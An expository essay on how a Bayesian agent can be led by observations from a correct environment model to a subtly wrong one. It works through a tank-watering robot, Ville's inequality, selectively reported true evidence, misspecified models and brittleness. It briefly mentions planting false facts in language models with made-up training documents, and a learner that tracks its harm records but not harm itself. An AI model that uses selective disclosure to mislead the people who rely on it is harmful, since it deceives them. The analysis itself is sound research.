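# Whether a fixed set of observations can lead an agent from a good environment model to a subtly wrong one

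## The question and the terms it needs

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a thermostat or a delivery drone. It uses an environment model to predict its next observations from its past observations and the actions it might take. Most agents see only part of their environment, so their models have to fill in the rest, and several different accounts of the unseen part can fit the same observations equally well. Suppose an agent has learned a correct model and keeps receiving observations that a slightly wrong model would also explain. The question is when those observations can lead the agent to replace the correct model with the wrong one.

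The answer matters because agents plan with their models. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a pizza delivery drone. Its goal is harmless, but its map labels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The first delivery would reveal that error. A subtly wrong model is harder to detect because it predicts the agent's usual observations well but is wrong about something the agent never observes directly, or about some action the agent could take.

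### Agents, histories and models

Many authors call an environment model a "world model", but they also use the term for several other things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds it used for learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Acting with Reasoning*, defines a model as a representation of the world's state at a particular time, of its dynamics, or of both, and adds that a model can be useful even when it is incomplete and inaccurate. The question of wrong models mainly concerns a model's predictions of what the agent will observe depending on which action it takes.

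The standard mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each time step *t*, the environment is in a state *z*ₜ that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation *x*ₜ, which depends on the state but usually leaves much of it out and may contain noise. The agent then chooses an action *a*ₜ, and the environment moves to a new state *z*ₜ₊₁ that depends on the old state, the action and chance. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far, *h*ₜ = (*x*₁, *a*₁, *x*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). A policy π(*a* | *h*) is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, from that history. Zhu points out that old entries in the history can stay useful even for an agent that sees the whole current state, because past changes of state help reveal how the environment works.

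An environment model in this setting has two parts. One gives the probability of each observation in each state, and the other gives the probability of each next state after each action. The actual environment may not match these probabilities. A hidden variable, also called a latent variable, is a quantity in the model that the agent never observes directly.

An agent can be unsure which state its environment is in, or which model of the environment is right. In the basic loop that Levine sets out, the agent updates only its belief about the state and keeps the model fixed, although an agent can also learn unknown features of the dynamics by treating them as another hidden variable. The danger at issue concerns uncertainty about the model. A Bayesian learner handles this uncertainty by giving every candidate model a probability, called the prior before the learner takes in some observations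 and the posterior afterwards. To get the posterior, the learner multiplies each model's prior by the probability that model assigned to the observations, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

### The watering robot

Take a robot that waters plants from a ten-litre tank. A pump refills the tank and a valve lets water out to the plants. The robot can send a refill command or a watering command, each for one litre. It can also open the lid and look in, but it never does this in its ordinary routine. A gauge on the side of the tank has a needle that runs from 0 to 10, and the robot normally observes only this needle. It can't see the plants.

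A counter moves the needle up one mark for every refill command and down one mark for every watering command. The installer set the needle to 10 when the tank was full, but it has no connection to the water. This is the counter model, which the robot has learned. In the rival water model, the needle measures the water in the tank.

Each morning the robot waters the plants, and the needle drops from 10 to 9. Each evening the robot refills the tank, and the needle returns to 10. As long as the pump works, both models predict exactly these readings. If the pump blocks, the tank loses a litre every morning and gets none back, but the evening refill command still moves the needle up to 10. After ten mornings the tank is empty, although the needle still reads 10 every evening, and from the eleventh morning the plants get no water.

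| | Counter model (true) | Water model (false) |
|---|---|---|
| What moves the needle | Commands | Water |
| Evening reading, pump working | 10 | 10 |
| Evening reading, pump blocked | Still 10 | One mark lower each day |
| A dry tank under a needle at 10 | Possible | Impossible |

A robot with the counter model can work out that the needle will never show a blockage, so it has a reason to lift the lid every few days. A robot with the water model has no such reason, because it takes the needle's return to 10 each evening as proof that the pump delivered. During a blockage, it goes on sending commands while the plants die.

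Once the pump has failed, opening the lid would tell the models apart. A day after the failure, there are nine litres inside while the needle reads 10, which the water model rules out. While the pump still works, both models predict ten litres inside, so the robot would have to scoop out a litre and watch whether the needle drops. Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, gives the general method, which is to find an observation or an intervention for which the two models' predictions differ by more than a chosen margin. The robot's routine includes no such observation or intervention. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, note that a model can be exactly right about everything an agent has experienced while all the ambiguity lies in actions the agent has not tried.

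Something close to the dry tank happened in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then jammed open, while the control-room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam without the operators knowing. No instrument measured the water over the reactor core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The operators inferred that the core had enough water from the level in another tank, the pressurizer. That inference was safe in normal operation but false this time. Because the pressurizer was close to overfilling, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated and partly melted. The accident is evidence that a subtly wrong model can do serious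 damage. It doesn't show observations driving out a correct model, because the operators had no better model of the pressurizer to begin with.

### Two readings of the question

"A fixed set of observations" can mean a finished body of evidence, such as a month of needle readings, in which case the question is which models explain it. It can also mean a particular later sequence, fed in order to an agent that already has a model, in which case the question is which model the agent holds at the end. These questions can have different answers. Even if both models fit the month of readings perfectly, a robot that began with strong grounds for the counter model may never abandon it.

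Philosophers of science discuss both readings as underdetermination, the idea that the available evidence may not be enough to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. What the encyclopedia calls contrastive underdetermination starts, like the first reading, with a given body of evidence, and the problem is that it supports more than one theory.

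Holist underdetermination concerns how to revise a body of beliefs when new evidence comes in. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that no hypothesis can be tested alone, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They also tried to explain Mercury's orbit with another planet, Vulcan, but this failed. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He described beliefs as a web that meets experience only at its edges, and argued that a conflict with experience leaves much choice about which beliefs to change.

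This is close to the second reading, but Duhem and Quine start from a failed prediction. In the watering robot's case, both models predict every ordinary reading correctly, so no failure ever prompts the robot to revise anything.

It matters whether further evidence could distinguish the rival models. In Bas van Fraassen's well-known example it could not, because Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moves at a constant velocity. The philosopher Kyle Stanford answers that such rivals only add to a theory a claim for which, by the theory's own account, there can be no evidence, so scientists can drop the claim and keep everything they had reason to believe. That answer does not resolve the problem with the water model, because a robot that plans with it behaves differently and the plants die as a result. Stanford's own worry is closer to the robot's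 situation. It concerns rivals that present evidence supports about equally and that later evidence could distinguish, including rivals nobody has yet thought of.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that the boundary of the observable shifts as instruments improve, so a later test may separate two theories that no test can separate today. They also hold that theories with identical predictions can differ in how well evidence supports them, for instance when one follows from a more general theory that has evidence of its own. A robot that knew how the manufacturer builds its gauges could favour the counter model because of that knowledge, which it could not get from needle readings. In Bayesian terms, the knowledge would enter through the prior.

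### What it is to be led

The philosophical debate is largely about what evidence justifies. For an agent, there is also the simpler question of what a given learner will do, and "led" can describe quite different events.

A Bayesian robot can reason correctly and still be misled by the evidence. Suppose the needle trembles briefly after each refill because of a loose spring. A float on disturbed water would also tremble, so the trembling is more probable under the water model than under the counter model. The robot therefore shifts some of its confidence from the counter model to the water model.

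A robot can also switch models because it breaks a tie differently. If both models make every reading equally probable, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged from the prior, so models that start out equally likely stay equally likely. A robot that plans with one model at a time still has to pick one, using a rule that doesn't come from the data, such as preferring the model that has the shorter description or takes less computation. If that rule changes, or if the robot picks at random each morning, it can begin the day with the water model without having learned anything new.

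The learning procedure itself can also drift. A neural network usually has one large set of numerical parameters rather than a list of candidate models with a probability for each. Training adjusts these parameters after each batch of data to reduce prediction error. Many settings of the parameters may predict ordinary days perfectly. Random noise in the adjustments, or a built-in pull towards small parameters, could therefore move the network from a setting that behaves like the counter model to one that behaves like the water model without reducing its accuracy on those days.

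A guarantee against one of these events need not cover the others. The philosopher John Earman made a similar point about science in 1993, that nobody can judge how serious underdetermination is without first specifying the method of inference. Behaviour can also change without a change of model. Takahashi, writing about people who read the same documents and disagree, distinguishes between people who share a model but differ because one looks further ahead or changes their mind less readily, and people whose learned models have diverged. Two robots with the same counter model could differ in the first, milder way over how often to lift the lid.

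### Where agent foundations starts

Agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that looks for a general theory of agents, often starts with an agent that has already finished learning. According to *World model*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, the group expects to obtain many of its results by assuming that the agent "has a reasonable world model", whether it started with one or learned it by a process that the theory need not specify. This is a working assumption, and Altair explains in *About this wiki* that the wiki's purpose is to communicate a research agenda, not to persuade.

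Dovetail does allow for error. An agent could not hold a perfect copy of its world, so a useful definition of a model needs some measure of how wrong the model is, either a number ε greater than zero or a partial ordering if some models' errors cannot be compared. Judging by the tank example, the choice of measure will matter a good deal. If ε is the average prediction error over ordinary days, the water model has an ε of zero, and a theorem about agents with small ε would apply to the robot even though it lets its plants die.

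Learning may also fail to supply a reasonable model. A model is identifiable if the distribution of the available data fixes it uniquely, up to harmless relabelling. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) describes identifiability as "theoretically underexplored" for models that predict the effects of actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, raises a more basic difficulty. Bayesian reasoning starts with a large collection of possible environments and rules out those that conflict with the agent's observations. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and cannot store even one fully accurate description of it, so the collection never includes the true environment. A learner whose collection omits the true environment is misspecified. The watering robot is better placed because its candidates include the counter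 model.

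## How a run of observations can move an ideal learner to a false model

A Bayesian learner whose candidate models include the true one is the easiest to analyse. It can still come to favour a false model, but there is a limit on how often this happens. The limit is easiest to see in the odds between two models. Odds of 9 to 1 for the counter model mean that the watering robot considers it nine times as probable as the water model.

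### Odds and ties

In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observations are under one model than under the other. The learner can apply Bayes' rule to one observation at a time, using each day's posterior odds as the next day's prior odds, so the ratios from successive observations multiply.

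Observations that are equally probable under two models don't change the odds between them, because the likelihood ratio is 1. After a thousand ordinary days, the robot's odds are still 9 to 1. For the same reason, those days can't correct a robot that starts out believing the water model.

The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a joke theory of physics in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. The two theories make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative probability.

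In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a case closer to the tank. An AI system learns from records of whether harm occurred. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records will show harm. While the recorder works, the odds between these theories stay at their prior value. If the recorder fails, the data follow the second theory, and on average the odds shift towards it. The system then predicts its records correctly but is wrong about when harm occurs.

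When two models fit the observations equally well, the prior determines which one the learner favors. A common choice is a simplicity prior, a formal version of Occam's razor. The learner writes each model as a program in some fixed language and gives a program of *L* bits a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. A model that is *k* bits shorter than another therefore starts with 2ᵏ times the probability. A ten-bit difference gives odds of 1,024 to 1, and the robot's odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a difference of about 3.2 bits.

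The true model may not be the shorter one. In the water model, a single quantity both fills the tank and moves the needle, whereas the counter model needs a count as well as the water, so a robot with a simplicity prior could well start out favouring the water model. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and a language with a built-in counting instruction would shorten the counter model. Enough data will outweigh an initial advantage of a few bits if the two models make different predictions, but the advantage is permanent if their predictions are the same.

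### Ninety-one trembling readings

Both models predict the same needle positions, but they may differ in how often the needle's loose spring makes it tremble. Suppose the needle trembles after 80 percent of refills under the counter model and 84 percent under the water model. Each trembling reading is then 84/80 = 1.05 times as probable under the water model.

The odds must change by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 to go from 9 to 1 in favour of the counter model to 9 to 1 against it. Each trembling reading multiplies the odds against it by 1.05. Ninety in a row give a factor of 1.05⁹⁰, or 80.7, just short of 81, and the 91st brings it to 84.8. With one refill every evening, this takes three months, and the robot passes even odds after 46 evenings. It applies Bayes' rule correctly every time, and each reading changes the odds by only 5%.

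A still reading lowers the odds on the water model. It has a probability of 20 percent under the counter model and 16 percent under the water model, so it multiplies those odds by 0.8, which cancels the effect of between four and five trembling readings. If the counter model is true, about 18 of the 91 readings should be still, and the chance that none of them is still is 0.8⁹¹, or about 1.5 in a billion. The robot's risk of being misled is higher than that, because longer runs with a few still readings can also raise the odds on the water model by a factor of 81.

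### How rarely the true model loses

A short argument limits the total danger. Let *R* be the probability that the water model gives to all the readings so far, divided by the probability that the counter model gives them. Before any readings, *R* is 1. If the counter model is true, the next reading trembles with probability 0.80 and multiplies *R* by 1.05, or stays still with probability 0.20 and multiplies *R* by 0.80. The average multiplier is

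0.80 × 1.05 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 1

so *R* has no tendency to rise on average.

For any true model and any false rival, the average multiplier is at most 1. It is the sum, over all observations *x* that the true model allows, of *p*(*x*) × *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the true model and the rival assign to *x* given the history. The *p*'s cancel and leave the sum of the *q*'s, which can't exceed 1 and is less than 1 when the rival gives some probability to observations that the true model rules out. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses the same cancellation to prove that the posterior odds against a true model stay level on average. The likelihood ratio is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, which means that it is never negative and never rises on average.

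Suppose someone watches *R* and stops as soon as it reaches 81. Let *c* be the chance that this ever happens. *R* is at least 81 if the watcher stops and at least zero otherwise, so its final value averages at least 81*c*. That average can't exceed the starting value of 1, so *c* is at most 1/81, or about 1.2 percent. In general, the probability that the ratio ever reaches *b* is at most 1/*b*. This is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

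Even if a robot with the correct model took readings for a thousand years, the chance that its odds would ever reverse would be at most 1.2 percent. This limit holds no matter how long the robot collects data or how it chooses when to stop. A smaller shift is more likely. Falling to even odds takes a factor of 9, which has a probability of at most 1/9, or 11 percent.

The true chance is usually below 1/*b*. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the whole gap. The difference comes from overshoot (the ratio usually jumps past *b*), any average decline before the crossing, and runs where the ratio never crosses *b* but keeps some value. In the tank example only overshoot remains. *R* can cross 81 only through a trembling reading, which takes it to at most 85.05, so the robot's chance of ever reversing its odds is at least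 1/85.05, close to the upper bound of 1/81.

A learner usually has to weigh the true theory against many rivals, and among a thousand of them, one might fit the observations better by chance. Bengio and colleagues give a bound that covers any countable number of theories and doesn't require the observations to be independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If a robot starts with 90 percent credence in the true theory, the chance that its credence ever falls to 10 percent is therefore at most 1/9.

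That bound is weaker than 1/81 because their proof works with 1 divided by the true theory's posterior but doesn't use the fact that this quantity is never less than 1. De la Peña and colleagues show that subtracting a known minimum sharpens Ville's inequality. Subtracting 1 here brings the bound back to 1/81, however many rival theories share the other tenth of the prior.

A robot that loses the true model can recover it if informative readings continue. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior of the true theory goes to 1 when the observations are independent draws from that theory and no two theories in a countable class are identical. But recovery can be slow. Under the counter model, the logarithm of *R* falls by about 0.0056 per reading on average, so getting from 81 back to 1 takes roughly 785 readings, or more than two years at one reading per evening.

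In the meantime, the robot's predictions are less affected than its beliefs. A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of its models. If the counter model, which is the true one, has a prior of 0.9, this average gives any sequence of readings, however long, at least 0.9 times the probability that the counter model gives it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses bounds of this kind, in which the limit on total error grows as the prior of the true environment shrinks. If the true model is 100 bits long, a simplicity prior limits the total prediction error to 100 bits, as measured by the logarithm of the probability.

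These are reassuring limits on errors about the needle. They don't limit errors about the water in a tank that the robot never opens.

### The policy drops out

The bound holds even if the robot chooses its actions by a bad policy that steers it into misleading readings. The probability a model gives to a whole history is the product of the policy's probability of picking each action, given the history so far, and the model's probability of each observation, given the history so far and the action. The policy's factors are the same under both models, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio.

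Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) note in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that a Bayesian agent's posterior over environment models does not depend on its policy, provided that the policy gave some probability to the actions the agent took. Each remaining factor in the likelihood ratio averages at most 1 under the true model, whatever the action. Ville's inequality therefore holds whether the policy is careful, random, or designed by an enemy to confuse the robot.

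The policy must choose actions using only the history. If a technician who can see the water picks the robot's commands, the commands carry information about the tank, and their probabilities may differ between the models. A policy can also keep the ratio at 1 forever by avoiding every action that would distinguish the models. The inequality protects a robot that already has the right model, but it doesn't help a robot with the wrong model discover the error.

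### True reports that mislead

Ville's inequality assumes that each observation reaches the learner with the probability that the true model gives it. Someone who selects which observations to pass on after seeing them can break this assumption, even if they report each one accurately.

Suppose a fair coin lands heads 50 times and tails 50 times. A reporter passes on all 50 heads but only 10 of the tails. The learner is comparing the fair coin with a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time. Each head is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times more probable under the biased model, and each tail is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as probable. The 60 reports give the biased model a factor of

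1.6⁵⁰ × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 million

A learner who starts with odds of 999 to 1 on the fair coin ends with odds of about 1,700 to 1 on the biased one. Every report in this example is true, unlike the made-up documents that researchers have used to train false facts into language models.

The bound fails because the average multiplier is no longer 1. If the reporter reports every head but only one tail in five, then five reports in six are heads, and each report multiplies the odds on the biased coin by 1.4 on average. Similarly, if a data logger at the tank saved only the trembling readings, the robot would reverse its odds after 91 entries, even though the needle trembled exactly as often as the counter model predicts.

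This differs from choosing actions because the reporter chooses after seeing the coin, while a robot following a policy chooses each action before anyone knows what it will observe.

Drug companies, like the reporter, have had the chance to withhold results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) mentions Merck, which delayed releasing data from trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. It also cites a count of 4,209 trials that owed results to the US Food and Drug Administration, of which about 41 percent reported within the required year. The paper defines a receiver's "naive belief" as the belief the receiver would hold if the disclosed results were the only ones, and the learner in the coin example holds this belief.

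A naive receiver still reasons correctly from its own assumptions. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves for one such case that a receiver who takes the displayed evidence at face value is an exact Bayesian with a misspecified model. This receiver wrongly assumes that what the sender discloses doesn't depend on the evidence or the truth.

A learner that models the selection can correct for it. Suppose it knows that the reporter passes on every head and a random fifth of the tails. Under that rule, 5/6 of the reports from a fair coin would be heads, against about 95 percent from the biased coin. Ten tails in 60 reports then favour the fair coin by about 350 to 1. If the learner also knows that there were 100 flips, it can infer that the 40 missing ones were tails, which gives it as much information about the coin as the full record would.

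| What the learner uses | Resulting evidence |
|---|---|
| All 100 flips | 4.9 billion to 1 for the fair coin |
| 60 reports at face value | 1.7 million to 1 for the biased coin |
| 60 reports and the selection rule | 350 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 60 reports, the selection rule and the number of flips | 4.9 billion to 1 for the fair coin |

Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, proves related results for people who learn from a selective record of what others did. Missing observations are informative there too, and Bayesian agents can correct for the selection with a method similar to weighting each observation by the inverse of its chance of appearing. In the coin example, each reported tail would count five times, restoring the 50-50 balance.

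The correction depends on knowing how the selection works and how much is missing. Dai and colleagues find that a sender's inability to promise full disclosure does no harm when the receiver knows how many extra experiments the sender could have run. The sender can then run that many uninformative ones and disclose them all, which proves that nothing is hidden. When the receiver doesn't know the number, the sender can't use this proof.

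### A cause that neither model contains

A learner can also lack the true model, even without selection, because its models overlook a cause. Suppose a pipe in the wall vibrates whenever the pump runs, so the needle trembles after every refill, and neither tank model includes the pipe. The robot now gets a trembling reading on each of its first 91 evenings, and its odds are certain to reverse.

The counter model is still right about what moves the needle up and down. It loses because its estimate of how often the needle trembles, which has nothing to do with the water, is slightly further off than the other model's. Bayes' rule scores each model on all its predictions together, so a model that is right about the important predictions can still lose because of an irrelevant detail.

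*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the general result that, when no candidate model is true, the posterior settles under fairly mild conditions on the candidate with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real source of the data. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an observation's probability under the real source to its probability under the model. For the two tank models, the posterior eventually settles on the water model if the pipe shakes the needle more than about 82 percent of the time, and on the counter model if less often. Jewson notes that more data generally doesn't help, because it only makes the learner surer of the nearest wrong model.

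The nearest model can be badly wrong about rare events. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider a learner that fits a bell curve to data from some other distribution. It learns the correct mean and standard deviation, but it can underestimate the chance of a value six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 14 million. They admit that the example is extreme and that moderate amounts of data would reveal the error. The error would be much harder to detect if the distribution had a bell-shaped middle and somewhat heavier tails.

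One remedy is to give the data less weight by using a tempered posterior, which raises every likelihood to a power *w* below 1. When *w* is one half, the robot needs 181 trembling readings instead of 91 to reverse its odds. Tempering delays the error, but it doesn't change which of two fixed models the learner eventually favors.

Miller and Dunson (2015) go further in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*. Their learner judges a model by how likely it is to produce data close to what was observed, rather than exactly what was observed. They approximate this by raising the likelihood to a power that shrinks as data accumulate, so the total weight of the evidence levels off. This keeps the effect of a 5 percent discrepancy from growing without limit, but real evidence also builds up less.

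Adding the missing cause works better, even if the robot considers it unlikely. Suppose the robot reserves 1 percent of each tank model's prior for a version with a vibrating pipe, which makes the needle tremble every time. The odds on the counter model fall from 9:1 to about 4.7:1 over the first 18 evenings. They then recover, because the versions with a pipe gain most of the probability and all make the same prediction about the trembling. By the ninety-first evening, the odds are back to almost exactly 9:1. This requires the robot's designer to think of the pipe, or at least to allow for the trembling to have an unknown cause. The problem is harder for an agent whose own actions shape its data.

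### Very large classes of models

In the robot's case, the true model had a positive prior probability. A learner can give every model a positive prior if the class is countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all computer programs can. But the possible distributions of a continuous quantity are uncountable, so almost all of them must have a prior of zero. A bound that depends on the true model's prior then becomes useless.

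In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins found a condition under which a learner's predictions still become accurate. Suppose that every event with a positive probability under the truth also has a positive probability under the learner's overall forecast. Then, with probability 1, the learner's forecasts of the entire future approach the true ones, and the largest disagreement about any future event shrinks to zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents this theorem, known as the merging of opinions, as a result about players who start with different priors. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is also essentially necessary.

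Any learner that gives the true model a positive prior probability meets the condition, but one with a continuous prior may not. Suppose a learner doesn't know how biased a coin is and spreads its prior evenly over chances of heads from 0 to 1. It then gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads being exactly one half. If the coin is fair, that share is certain to be one half. The learner's forecast for the next flip approaches one half, but the probability it gives to that long-run share stays at zero.

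Merging also concerns only predictions. If there is no trembling and the pumps never fail, two robots that are each committed to a different tank model will agree on every future reading from the first day, but they will never agree on what makes the needle move.

When the class of models is large, a learner's beliefs about the models themselves can fail to settle on the true one. Statisticians call a posterior consistent if it closes in on the truth as data accumulate. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published examples in which it doesn't. In one, the learner tries to find the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape, using standard priors for both the centre and the shape. According to *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015), the discovery surprised statisticians, who had believed that most priors work well apart from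 some abnormal cases.

*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) gives an example that is easier to follow and that arose in work Linero was reviewing. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior over whole distributions. The prior is defined by an initial guess at the distribution and a number α, which is how many observations the guess counts as. After *N* data points, the learner's estimate is a weighted average of the guess, with weight α/(α + *N*), and the observed frequencies, with weight *N*/(α + *N*). If α is fixed, the guess's weight approaches zero as *N* grows.

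The problem arises when the learner also infers α from the data. A distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, so samples from it tend to repeat exactly, especially when α is small. Measurements of a continuous quantity never repeat exactly. The learner therefore treats the lack of repeats as evidence that α is large, and a large α makes it rely more on its initial guess. This happens with any set of measurements in which no two are the same.

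The outcome depends on how quickly the prior on α falls off at large values. If it falls off as fast as a bell curve, the learner converges on the truth. If it falls off exponentially, the learner converges on a fixed mixture of the truth and its initial guess. With an exponential prior of rate 1, the guess makes up about 32 percent of that mixture. If the prior has a heavier tail, as a Cauchy distribution does, the learner ends up believing its initial guess entirely, however much data it has.

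This doesn't contradict Ville's inequality, because the true distribution had a prior of zero. The prior did give positive probability to distributions arbitrarily close to the truth, in the sense that they assign similar probabilities to ranges of values, but that kind of closeness is too weak to rule out this result. A theorem that Lorraine Schwartz published in 1965 uses a stronger condition that is sufficient. It requires the prior to give positive probability to the set of models within any given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. Every model in that set must make the data nearly as probable as the truth does, and in Linero's example no model does.

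Small mistakes in setting up the problem are another concern. Owhadi and colleagues show that a tiny change to a model can produce almost any conclusion, which they call brittleness. They measure the change by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

The simplest example has one hidden number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one reading, which falls at one half. The learner wants to estimate the average of the quantity it is measuring, which is near 1 when θ is near 1. With the original model, its estimate is one half. The altered model differs only in that, for every θ below 0.999, it cuts the probability of a reading very close to one half to about a billionth. A reading at one half then practically rules out every θ below 0.999, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. The affected range of readings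 can be made narrow enough to bring the two models as close as anyone likes. For most ordinary models of continuous data, the theorem shows that such changes can lead to any conclusion, however many measurements there are, provided they are precise enough.

One objection is that the altered model has its gap exactly where the reading fell, so its designer must have known the reading in advance. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior given the data. This is a fair defence of the method, but the objection still matters a good deal for an agent that fixes its candidate models before it observes anything. Such an agent would be misled only if it had a bad model and was also unlucky, since the chance that a reading lands in a narrow gap is roughly proportional to the gap's width. Owhadi and colleagues also state that Bayesian methods are robust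 when the number of possible outcomes is finite, which covers a needle with eleven marks but not a fine digital approximation of a continuous reading.

Their second calculation is harder to dismiss. It assumes that each model in a class differs from a reference model by at most a factor of γ in the probability it gives each data point, and that the learner's estimate of some quantity is at most one half before it sees any data. After *n* data points, the estimate can be at most 1/(1 + γ⁻²ⁿ). If γ is 1, all the models make the data equally probable and the estimate can't change, so the learner is perfectly stable but learns nothing. If γ is 1.05, 45 data points raise the limit from 0.5 to 0.99. The trembling needle misled the robot in the same way, through a 5 percent discrepancy that compounded.

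In *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Sprungk (2019) answers the brittleness results with a stability guarantee. A small change to the prior changes the posterior by at most 2/*Z* times as much in total variation, where *Z* is the average probability of the data under the prior. A similar bound holds for changes to the likelihood if they are measured by the average difference in log-likelihood.

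The two results are compatible because they use different measures of closeness. In the gap, the altered model's log-likelihood is about 21 lower than the original's for nearly every θ, so the two models are far apart by Sprungk's measure. This measure is more useful for an agent because it depends on how well each model predicts the data the agent received. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) points out that, in practice, such stability means that a more accurate model of how hidden quantities produce observations leads to a more accurate posterior, other things being equal.

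Sprungk's guarantee weakens as data accumulate, because *Z* shrinks and 2/*Z* grows, and the learner does become more sensitive to its prior. For a continuous class, Sprungk shows that a change to the prior smaller than any chosen ε can remove all probability from a small region around the truth. With enough data, the original learner converges on the truth, while the altered one settles elsewhere. Owhadi and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a learner's prior gives no probability to anything near the truth. Moving any share of that prior, however small, to the truth and its close neighbours in Kullback-Leibler divergence makes the learner converge on the truth.

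## Hidden mechanisms that no observation can tell apart

The watering robot could tell the counter model from the water model by opening the lid of its tank. Suppose someone welds the lid shut, and the robot compares two versions of the counter model. In one, the pump fails about once a year, and in the other, about once a week. The needle follows the robot's commands in both, so the two versions are observationally equivalent, meaning they give every sequence of readings the same probability, whatever commands the robot sends. No amount of data changes the odds between them, although the plants do much worse if the pump fails weekly.

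In this example the pump doesn't help predict the needle, so the robot could delete it from the model and predict just as well. In more troubling cases, every hidden state helps with prediction, but the data still don't determine how the states work.

### Equivalent models and relabelled states

The simplest setting is a hidden Markov model, which has hidden states but no actions. At each step, the current state produces an observation with certain probabilities, and then a new state follows with probabilities that depend only on the current one. For each observation *x*, let *M*ₓ be the table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that state *i* produces *x* and then gives way to state *j*. If the row *b* lists the probabilities of the starting states, the probability of a whole sequence is a product of these tables:

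*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *b* *M*ₓ₁ *M*ₓ₂ … *M*ₓₙ **1**

The **1** at the end is a column of ones, which sums the probabilities of all the final states. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (Weiss and Nadler, 2018) calls two hidden Markov models equivalent if they give the same probability to every sequence of outputs. A POMDP has a separate set of tables for each action, and two POMDPs are equivalent only if their predictions match under every sequence of actions.

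Some equivalent models differ only in the names of their states. A model with three states has 6 labellings, and one with ten states has about 3.6 million. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, note that this "label swapping" doesn't stop statisticians from estimating a model, although it can cause major problems for Bayesian methods. If a learner averages over two copies of a two-state model with their labels swapped, "state 1" becomes a blend of both states. Relabelling is harmless only if the agent also relabels everything that refers to the states. Otherwise, a robot with a stored instruction to avoid state 2 would start avoiding the wrong state.

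### Two coins in a box

Other equivalent models differ in what the states do. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) studies whether an observer can work out what each action does from seeing only the results. Its smallest example has two hidden actions and two equally likely results. These results fit a model in which each action always produces its own result, but they also fit one in which each action produces its own result 75 percent of the time and the other result 25 percent.

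The same numbers describe a person who draws one of two coins from a box at random, flips it, puts it back and reports only the result. The box may hold a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, or it may hold one coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time and another that does so 25 percent of the time. Either way, the reports look like flips of a fair coin. The difference would matter to an agent that could choose which coin to flip, because the first box would give it full control over the result.

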